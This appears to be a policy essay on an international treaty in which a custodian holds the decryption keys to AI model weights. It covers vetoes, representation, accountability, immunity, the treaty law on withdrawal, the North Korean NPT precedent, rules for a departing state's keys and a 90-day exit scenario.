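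Each argument seems right about a different kind of veto. A veto over new releases of a model that could help design a weapon mostly prevents harm, while one over the renewal of ordinary services mostly gives its holder bargaining power. The parties could also limit vetoes to listed grounds, such as a specific danger or a failed inspection, and let a panel overturn any veto made on other grounds. That would reduce extortion, although a determined government could usually find a listed ground to cite.

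Holders would need information about the model and its intended use to vote sensibly, but Sastry and colleagues warn that sharing it may expose commercial or personal secrets. They suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might prove that a model had passed an agreed test without disclosing the model's design. Holders would still have to argue about whether the test was a good one, because the proof could not show that.

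### Who would have a voice?

Most countries have had little part in international AI governance so far. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven rich democracies of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important initiatives. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the 193 UN member states, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

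Forethought admits that the nine founding members of its proposed project would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the choice as perhaps the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions. The defence has some force, since nine governments provide more of a check than one. Forethought judges that the project would be more legitimate than one run by the United States alone but less legitimate than one led by the UN.

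Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% of the equity to give free to countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. But only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and the free equity might not count as investment. Even if it did, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would have to buy more to get a seat, because its free share would be only about 0.9% if every UN member were in good standing.

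Funding also shapes accountability in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, appoint the director and veto the technical body's decisions. They could invite other parties of their choosing to debates and show them sensitive information. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The technical body would probably be highly accountable, but only to the United States and China. Buchanan and Keohane make the same criticism of the World Bank, which has long answered to its biggest donors rather than to the people its decisions affect.

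Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one collective approver, which would give them real power without adding dozens of vetoes. The bloc would need its own voting rule, and a great power might control it by winning over a few members. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends independent oversight bodies with equitable representation for the countries where most of the world's people live. Such a body could review the custodian's work without holding any key shares, so adding members would not slow releases.

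Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, doubts that giving states a voice would be enough. He argues that most states care more about getting access to frontier AI than about controlling it, and will not accept binding limits that seem meant to stop them from catching up with the leaders. He proposes a narrow agreement on extreme risks, combined with funded access to computing power and open models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain over peaceful nuclear technology, and many countries in the Global South think the nuclear states under-delivered. Under key custody, the treaty could promise poorer members approved copies of a restricted model and the money to run them.

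A custodian might also have to choose between two existing types of organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes Western-led AI bodies as clubs that admit states with shared values and concentrate on managing risk. WAICO, a Chinese-backed organisation, presents itself as open to any sovereign state and concerned with development. A treaty on decryption keys would also be meant to manage risk, but it could not require shared values if it wanted China as a member. It could admit any state that accepted inspections and reserve key shares for states that met stricter security requirements.

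Companies that own models present a different problem, because they have much of the expertise and a financial interest in the result. Chesterman observes that a few private companies largely decide which frontier systems to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies could have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Forethought would let companies buy equity but not vote, partly to make the project more legitimate. Denying companies a vote seems better for a custodian. A developer should be able to present evidence and appeal against a decision about its model, but a vote would let it help decide cases about its own models and its competitors'.

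Patients and others who depend on a model lack a government's power and a company's lawyers. Their own government may represent them, but if it is outside the treaty or indifferent to them, they will need another way to hold the custodian accountable. Buchanan and Keohane rely on independent groups that collect and interpret information and publicise abuses. A custodian's officials would have a reason to behave well because they would not know what these groups might work out. Such groups are less effective when the facts are secret, so a custodian could also appoint an ombudsman with security clearance to take up users' complaints.

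### How could people hold the custodian to account?

For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability requires standards, information and the ability to impose sanctions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for judging AI governance, based on the scholar Mark Bovens's three conditions of information, debate and judgment. Accountability is "strong" only if all three work, an independent forum exists and someone has demonstrably enforced the rules. It is "strained" if the information depends on self-reporting, and "failing" if any condition is missing. A new custodian could not be rated "strong" on its design alone, because it would not yet have a record of enforcement.

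Suppose the custodian refuses to renew a hospital's permission to load a diagnostic model. A fair procedure might go like this:

1. The custodian gives the hospital its reasons in plain language, including the rule it applied and the evidence it used.
2. It enters the refusal and the reasons in the signed log that every party receives.
3. The hospital keeps using the model on a short lease while it appeals, unless the custodian certifies an immediate danger.
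4. A panel whose members took no part in the refusal hears both sides and publishes its decision within two weeks.
5. If the refusal was wrong, the panel orders the holders to decide again and can award compensation.

A ministry could abuse the third step by appealing merely to gain two more weeks with a model, so the treaty could limit that step to narrow programs that the custodian had previously approved. For changes that affect many users, the custodian could publish a draft and respond to comments before deciding, as regulators in many countries do.

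If a defence ministry loads a model, the custodian may be unable to publish its reasons for releasing the key. Auditors from rival blocs could instead examine a random sample of secret releases and report only how many broke the rules. Because clean records would not show whether officers actually looked at the evidence, the auditors could also send test requests that the custodian ought to refuse, such as one from a machine with outdated software.

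Removing officials is the most direct sanction. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director serves a four-year term, renewable once. The council can recall the director, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States and China would apparently both have to agree. Neither could dismiss a director for resisting it, as the United States did to Bustani at the chemical weapons inspectorate with the support of other states. But either could block the recall of a director who secretly favoured it, or deny a second term to one who did not. A single, longer term would remove the problem of reappointment. An independent body could decide cases of serious misconduct, as the tribunal in Bustani's case required, so that no single government could force out an honest director or keep a corrupt one.

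Liability works better for wrongful refusals than for wrongful releases. A hospital wrongly refused access to a model can add up what it spent on a substitute. But if a custodian with a budget of $100 million a year negligently let someone steal a model that cost a billion dollars to train, it could not pay for the model, let alone for a disaster that followed. The member states would have to guarantee the larger sums. That would give them a reason to supervise the custodian closely, though it might also make them reluctant to approve any release.

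### Immunity and the right to complain

The immunity that would protect a custodian from its host state's courts could also leave the hospital with nowhere to bring a complaint. Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the UN's International Law Commission, describes this as a conflict between an organisation's immunity and a private party's right of access to justice, both well-established norms. He adds that organisations have far more disputes with private parties than with states or one another.

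The commission, which helps to develop and codify international law, adopted draft guidelines on such disputes on 29 May 2026, as the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports. That was only a first reading, and guidelines are recommendations, although some of these restate existing obligations. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explains how the drafting committee that he chaired tried to balance the two norms:

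- Guideline 9, addressed to states, calls on them to respect immunity so that organisations can work independently and effectively. The committee dropped the word "jurisdictional" so that the guideline would also cover the enforcement of judgments.
- Guideline 10, addressed to the organisations, asks those with immunity to try to settle disputes with private parties and to provide appropriate ways of doing so. It does not require them to reach a settlement.

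The drafters also wanted organisations and private parties to take account of any imbalance between them when choosing how to settle a dispute. That would matter to a small clinic in a dispute with a custodian that has its own lawyers and classified evidence.

Organisations already use several alternatives to national courts, including ombudsmen, fact-finding inquiries, inspection panels, claims commissions and review boards (United Nations, 2025). A key custodian could combine some of these. An ombudsman might settle a dispute over a delay in a few days, an inspection panel could investigate whether the custodian had treated a whole group of users unfairly, and a claims commission could award money.

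The treaty could give the custodian's keys, records and equipment complete immunity but protect officers only for acts done as part of their jobs. An officer who sold a key share should face trial. A director with sole power to lift immunity might protect a friend or an accomplice, while member states that could lift it by a simple majority might use the threat to influence an officer's decisions. An independent panel with judges from several blocs seems safer, provided it had to see evidence of a crime before lifting immunity.

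Such a panel must not become another way to obtain keys. If it could order a release directly, a state that had failed to coerce six key holders could try to coerce three judges instead. The panel could be allowed to pay compensation, lift an officer's immunity or extend a permission the holders had already granted, but any new release would still need the full quorum. A user who won an appeal might still not get the model if the holders refused again.

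## What happens to the keys when a state leaves the treaty?

A government that kept losing disputes with the custodian might leave the treaty. Its models would still be locked, and its officers might still hold shares of other states' keys. International law has rules for leaving treaties, but nobody wrote them with secret keys in mind.

### What the law settles and what it leaves open

Arms control treaties commonly let a member withdraw after giving notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. The general rules on withdrawal are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States has signed but not ratified that convention, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

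Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice.

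Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws from a treaty has no further duty to perform it (FCDO, 1980). Withdrawal does not affect "any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before then.

Both sides of a dispute over a key could rely on Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The departing state could argue that leaving the key with the custodian was a continuing duty that ended on the day of exit, so the custodian must return the key. The remaining parties could answer that the deposit was a completed act, which created a legal situation, the custodian's possession of the key, that withdrawal does not affect. The remaining parties would have a stronger case if the treaty made the custodian the owner of the key, and the departing state would have a stronger case if the treaty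 only required members to keep their models in custody. Because Article 70 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, the drafters could settle the legal question in a sentence, but they would still have to make sure that the right side physically had the key.

If one member is caught seriously violating the treaty, several governments could ask for their keys at once. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other members must agree unanimously to end the treaty for the violator. But if the violation radically changes every party's position, as a hidden model might, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. Article 72 bars states from obstructing the treaty's resumption during a suspension, which would presumably forbid them to destroy key shares.

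### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium, it announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993 but suspended the decision in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and claimed that it no longer had to allow inspections under its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records the agency's view that the agreement remained binding. Parties to a custody treaty could similarly disagree about whether a state that leaves is still bound by its obligations concerning a key.

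A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme from 1994, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. According to the IAEA (2002), it cut most of the seals at its reactor on 21 December. It soon removed the seals on a pond that held some 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium. The IAEA later recounted that inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later.

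North Korea cut the first seals 20 days before it announced, on 10 January 2003, that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It reasoned that all but one day of the notice period had already run in 1993, so only one more day was necessary (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). In 2009 the UN Security Council was still demanding that North Korea retract the announcement (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*).

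The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect but does not mention suspending one. A custody treaty could close this gap by providing that a revoked or suspended notice is void and that any new notice starts the full notice period again.

The larger problem was that the fuel rods were already in North Korea, and no treaty wording could have solved that. The seals revealed what North Korea was doing but could not stop it. A departing state could likewise take a complete key from a sealed device on its territory, regardless of the treaty's terms. The exit rule therefore matters only if enough of the key is held abroad to prevent the state from reconstructing it.

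### Four rules for the departing state's models

The parties could choose among at least four rules for a departing state's own models:

- **Return:** The holders give the state everything it needs to unlock its models.
- **Destroy:** The holders erase the key, so that nobody can read the encrypted files.
- **Freeze:** The holders keep their shares but release nothing until a set date or until the state rejoins.
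- **Keep in custody:** The state can go on using its models for approved purposes, under the same supervision as before.

A rough calculation shows how these rules affect a government's choices. Suppose a model would cost $1 billion to replace and the government sees a 20% chance that it will one day leave the treaty. The government would lose half the model's value in a one-year freeze, because newer models would appear in the meantime. It would lose 30% under continued custody, which is the value of the uses the custodian forbids. Suppose also that inspectors would find a hidden copy 60% of the time.

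| Rule | Loss if the state leaves | Expected loss when it joins | Penalty needed to deter a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | None | None | None |
| Destroy | $1 billion | $200 million | $133 million |
| Freeze for one year | $500 million | $100 million | $67 million |
| Keep in custody | $300 million | $60 million | $40 million |

In the last column, a hidden copy is valued only as insurance against the exit rule. Under the destroy rule, the copy is useful only if the state leaves (20%) and inspectors have not found it (40%), so its expected value is $80 million. The state has a 60% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed $133 million to deter hiding. A hidden copy would also allow forbidden uses while the state was still a member, so the real incentive to hide one would be greater under every rule.

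The more expensive a rule makes leaving, the less attractive it makes joining and the more valuable it makes a hidden copy. Better inspections can reduce the incentive to hide one. If inspectors found 90% of hidden copies, a penalty of about $22 million would be enough to deter states from hiding them under the destroy rule.

Returning the key would probably attract the most members, but a state could then unlock its model by giving notice and waiting. The treaty would restrict only states that were content to stay, although the remaining members would at least have warning of a departure. Destroying the key is safest for the other states if no copy exists. However, a state that planned to leave would train a replacement model before giving notice, and a state that permanently lost access to its model during a dispute might regard the destruction as an attack.

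A freeze allows the state to rejoin the treaty later. As the model ages, freezing it becomes almost as commercially damaging as destruction, but a model that can help design a virus may be just as dangerous when the freeze ends. Continued custody does the least harm to hospitals, but the departing state would have to keep accepting inspectors under a treaty it had rejected. If it expelled them, the holders would have to stop releasing the key.

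Nuclear suppliers already use versions of the return and custody rules. Under US law, a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country without nuclear weapons must let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the country tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards on whatever the United States supplied must also continue after the cooperation agreement ends. In 2009 the Security Council urged other suppliers to adopt similar terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the right of return should extend to plutonium or enriched uranium that a country produces with imported technology. The council also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing.

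These nuclear terms would suit a model that one state supplied to another. A nuclear supplier that demands its fuel back needs the other country to return it, while a model's supplier could refuse the next key release. But the model's supplier could not verify that it had recovered every copy, as a nuclear supplier can by weighing the returned uranium. The terms also offer little guidance for a model that the departing state developed itself.

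The parties could agree on different rules for different kinds of model. Destroying the key to a model that mainly helps to design viruses would deprive an honest government of little and protect everyone else. A leading state would probably insist on the return of the key to a general-purpose model on which it has spent billions, and the other parties might have to settle for a long notice period. Continued custody seems best for the keys to narrow models that hospitals use.

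### When the departing state holds shares of other states' keys

A departing state may hold a share of the other members' master key. The remaining holders can refresh their shares, but the departing state could still combine its old share with other old shares to reconstruct the key if enough of them survived.

The old set of shares becomes harmless once fewer than *k* survive, so the holders must destroy at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them. In a six-of-nine scheme, they must destroy at least four. If one state leaves and keeps its share, at least four of the other eight must erase theirs, which leaves at most five. If three states leave together and keep their shares, at least four of the remaining six must erase theirs.

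A state cannot prove that it has erased every copy of its old share, a 32-byte number. If each remaining state has an independent 10% chance of secretly keeping its old share, the chance that enough old shares survive to rebuild the key is about 0.0004 after one departure and 0.016 after three. Devices that block the export of shares and erase them on command would reduce the risk, if the parties trusted the devices.

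A new master key would not solve the problem either, even if the owner re-encrypted the weights, because a departing state that had copied the old encrypted file and its wrapped data key could wait for a chance to collect old shares.

The remaining states also have to divide the master key again before too many holders leave. In a six-of-nine scheme, this requires six holders. If four states left with their shares, the other five could neither use the key nor divide it again, and every model under it would stay locked. The treaty could require a new division after each notice of withdrawal, before the withdrawal took effect.

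With the chips that Aarne and Petrie propose, an approving state that left the treaty could block the removal of its own public key. Even if the other approvers could extend the old rules without that state, removing its key would be a change of rules, which it could block by not signing. Before they made the first chip, the parties would need to design a way to remove a former approver.

### Who speaks for the state?

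A custodian may also receive conflicting instructions from people who each claim to represent the same state. The Bank of England faced this problem with about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold. In 2019 the British government recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, while Nicolás Maduro still controlled the country. Each man appointed a board to run Venezuela's central bank, and both boards claimed authority over the gold.

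The Bank of England left the English courts to decide who controlled Venezuela's gold. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó as president, so the host state's foreign policy largely determined who could instruct the custodian. Further litigation followed over rulings by Venezuelan courts, and the gold was still in the vault when the opposition voted to dissolve Guaidó's interim government at the end of 2022.

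If two people claim to lead a state, one might give notice of withdrawal while the other denies that the state is leaving. The Vienna Convention generally accepts the signature of a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, but this doesn't settle which claimant holds the office. With key shares in nine countries, the holders might follow different claimants. In Venezuela's presidential dispute, the United States and the United Kingdom backed Guaidó, while Russia and China backed Maduro.

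A treaty could adopt an outside test of which government represents a state, such as whose delegates the UN General Assembly has seated. Until that was settled, the key holders could refuse new releases and suspend any notice of withdrawal, but continue to renew permissions for hospitals. Hospitals would need this exception because, while disputed gold can be held for three years until a judgment without losing anything, a hospital cannot go that long without its diagnostic program.

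### What AI proposals provide

Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project has no withdrawal clause. Permanent terms would replace it within five years of the creation of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a founding member might have no right to leave before then. If it left anyway, it would still have its part of the encrypted weights. Any six of the other eight founding members could continue to decrypt the models, but after four such departures the remaining five would be too few to do so.

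Scher and colleagues propose much stricter terms. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help show that it could no longer train or deploy dangerous AI. Under supervision, it would either move its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment to sites abroad that the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military action if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that the terms are strict because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, which makes a departing member especially dangerous.

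These terms cover chips but not keys or existing weights. The departing state could keep its models and run them on any group of chips within the draft's limit of 16 NVIDIA H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough for many smaller models but slightly too little for Kimi K3. The state could also give the weights to someone with more chips. If a treaty used both methods, key custody could fill this gap, and removing chips would make it harder to train a replacement.

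If the United States or China gave notice, it would apparently keep its veto on the Executive Council during the 12-month notice period and could refuse to approve any destination for its chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same exit clause but gives supervision to an international agency. Its 15-member council would decide most questions by majority, so a departing great power could not block the process alone.

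Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They mention additional barriers to leaving: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, licences that several states must renew, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize the equipment. A treaty could also place the machines that run restricted models in third countries. The host country could then stop a departing state from breaking into the enclaves, but the state would depend on that host for as long as it was a member.

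### Leaving slowly

A state can also prepare to leave without giving notice. Aarne and Petrie write that a country able to make its own chips could gradually exit an agreement by producing chips without the agreed controls. They expect a gradual exit to give others time to react, and suggest distributing the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. When they wrote in 2025, no state had its own complete supply chain for the most advanced chips.

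With new chips, the state could train another model outside the treaty, even though it would still lack the key to the locked one. The locked model would matter less each year, and by the time the state gave notice, even the destroy rule might do the state little harm. Inspectors who watched only the custodian's log would see an ordinary member making fewer and fewer requests, so they would also need to watch chip factories, electricity use and the hiring of researchers.

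### If the custodian itself collapses

Sanctions, bankruptcy or a wave of departures could destroy the custodian while the treaty remained in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. Article 61 lets a party withdraw if something indispensable to carrying out the treaty is permanently lost, which might include the custodian's only master key. If the loss is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. A state cannot rely on Article 61 if its own violation caused the loss, so a state that sabotaged the custodian would remain bound.

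The return rule could speed up a collapse. If governments expected the custodian to fail, each would want to recover its key before its rivals did, much as depositors hurry to empty a failing bank. The treaty could remove the advantage of being first by requiring all the keys to be returned on the same day. That would lift the restrictions on every model at once, so the parties might prefer to name a successor custodian in advance and use mass return only if the successor also failed.

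States that already hold the shares themselves could keep approving releases without the custodian's staff, provided each had its own software and list of approved programs. Hospitals could keep using their existing permissions during the change. If a scheme requiring six of nine shares fell to seven holders, those seven should divide the key again immediately, because losing two more would lock them all out.

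### Ninety days from notice to exit

Suppose a state gives notice on day 0 and leaves the treaty on day 90. It holds one of nine key shares, any six of which are enough for decryption. Its military laboratory runs a restricted general-purpose model on 30-day leases, and its hospitals use a narrow diagnostic program. When the state leaves, the treaty freezes the laboratory's model but keeps the hospital program in custody.

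| Day | What the departing state can do | What the other states can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask for extra copies of its model before the freeze | Confirm who signed the notice; refuse new copies and new programs |
| 1–10 | Obstruct inspectors; try to extract the weights from a running enclave | Station inspectors beside the machines; divide the master key among the eight and erase the old shares |
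| 11–59 | Bargain for the return of its key; train a replacement | Offer concessions; look for hidden copies and uncontrolled chips |
| 60–89 | Use its remaining leases; revoke the notice | Shorten every new laboratory lease so that it ends by day 90; treat any later notice as a fresh start |
| 90 | Expel the inspectors; keep the encrypted file and the machines | Freeze the laboratory's key; renew hospital permissions only while inspectors have access |

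An ordinary 30-day lease granted on day 89 would let the laboratory use the model until day 119, which is 29 days after its government had left the treaty.

The running machines are a bigger risk. From day 0 the state has a strong reason to attack the enclaves, and it needs to succeed only once. The other key holders would be safest if they shut down the laboratory's copies immediately, but a government that expected this would extract the weights before giving notice. They could instead replace the laboratory's 30-day leases with daily ones and let it keep running the model for as long as inspectors stayed beside the machines. If the state expelled the inspectors on day 20, the holders would have to stop renewing the leases that day, although this would not recover any weights that the state had already copied.
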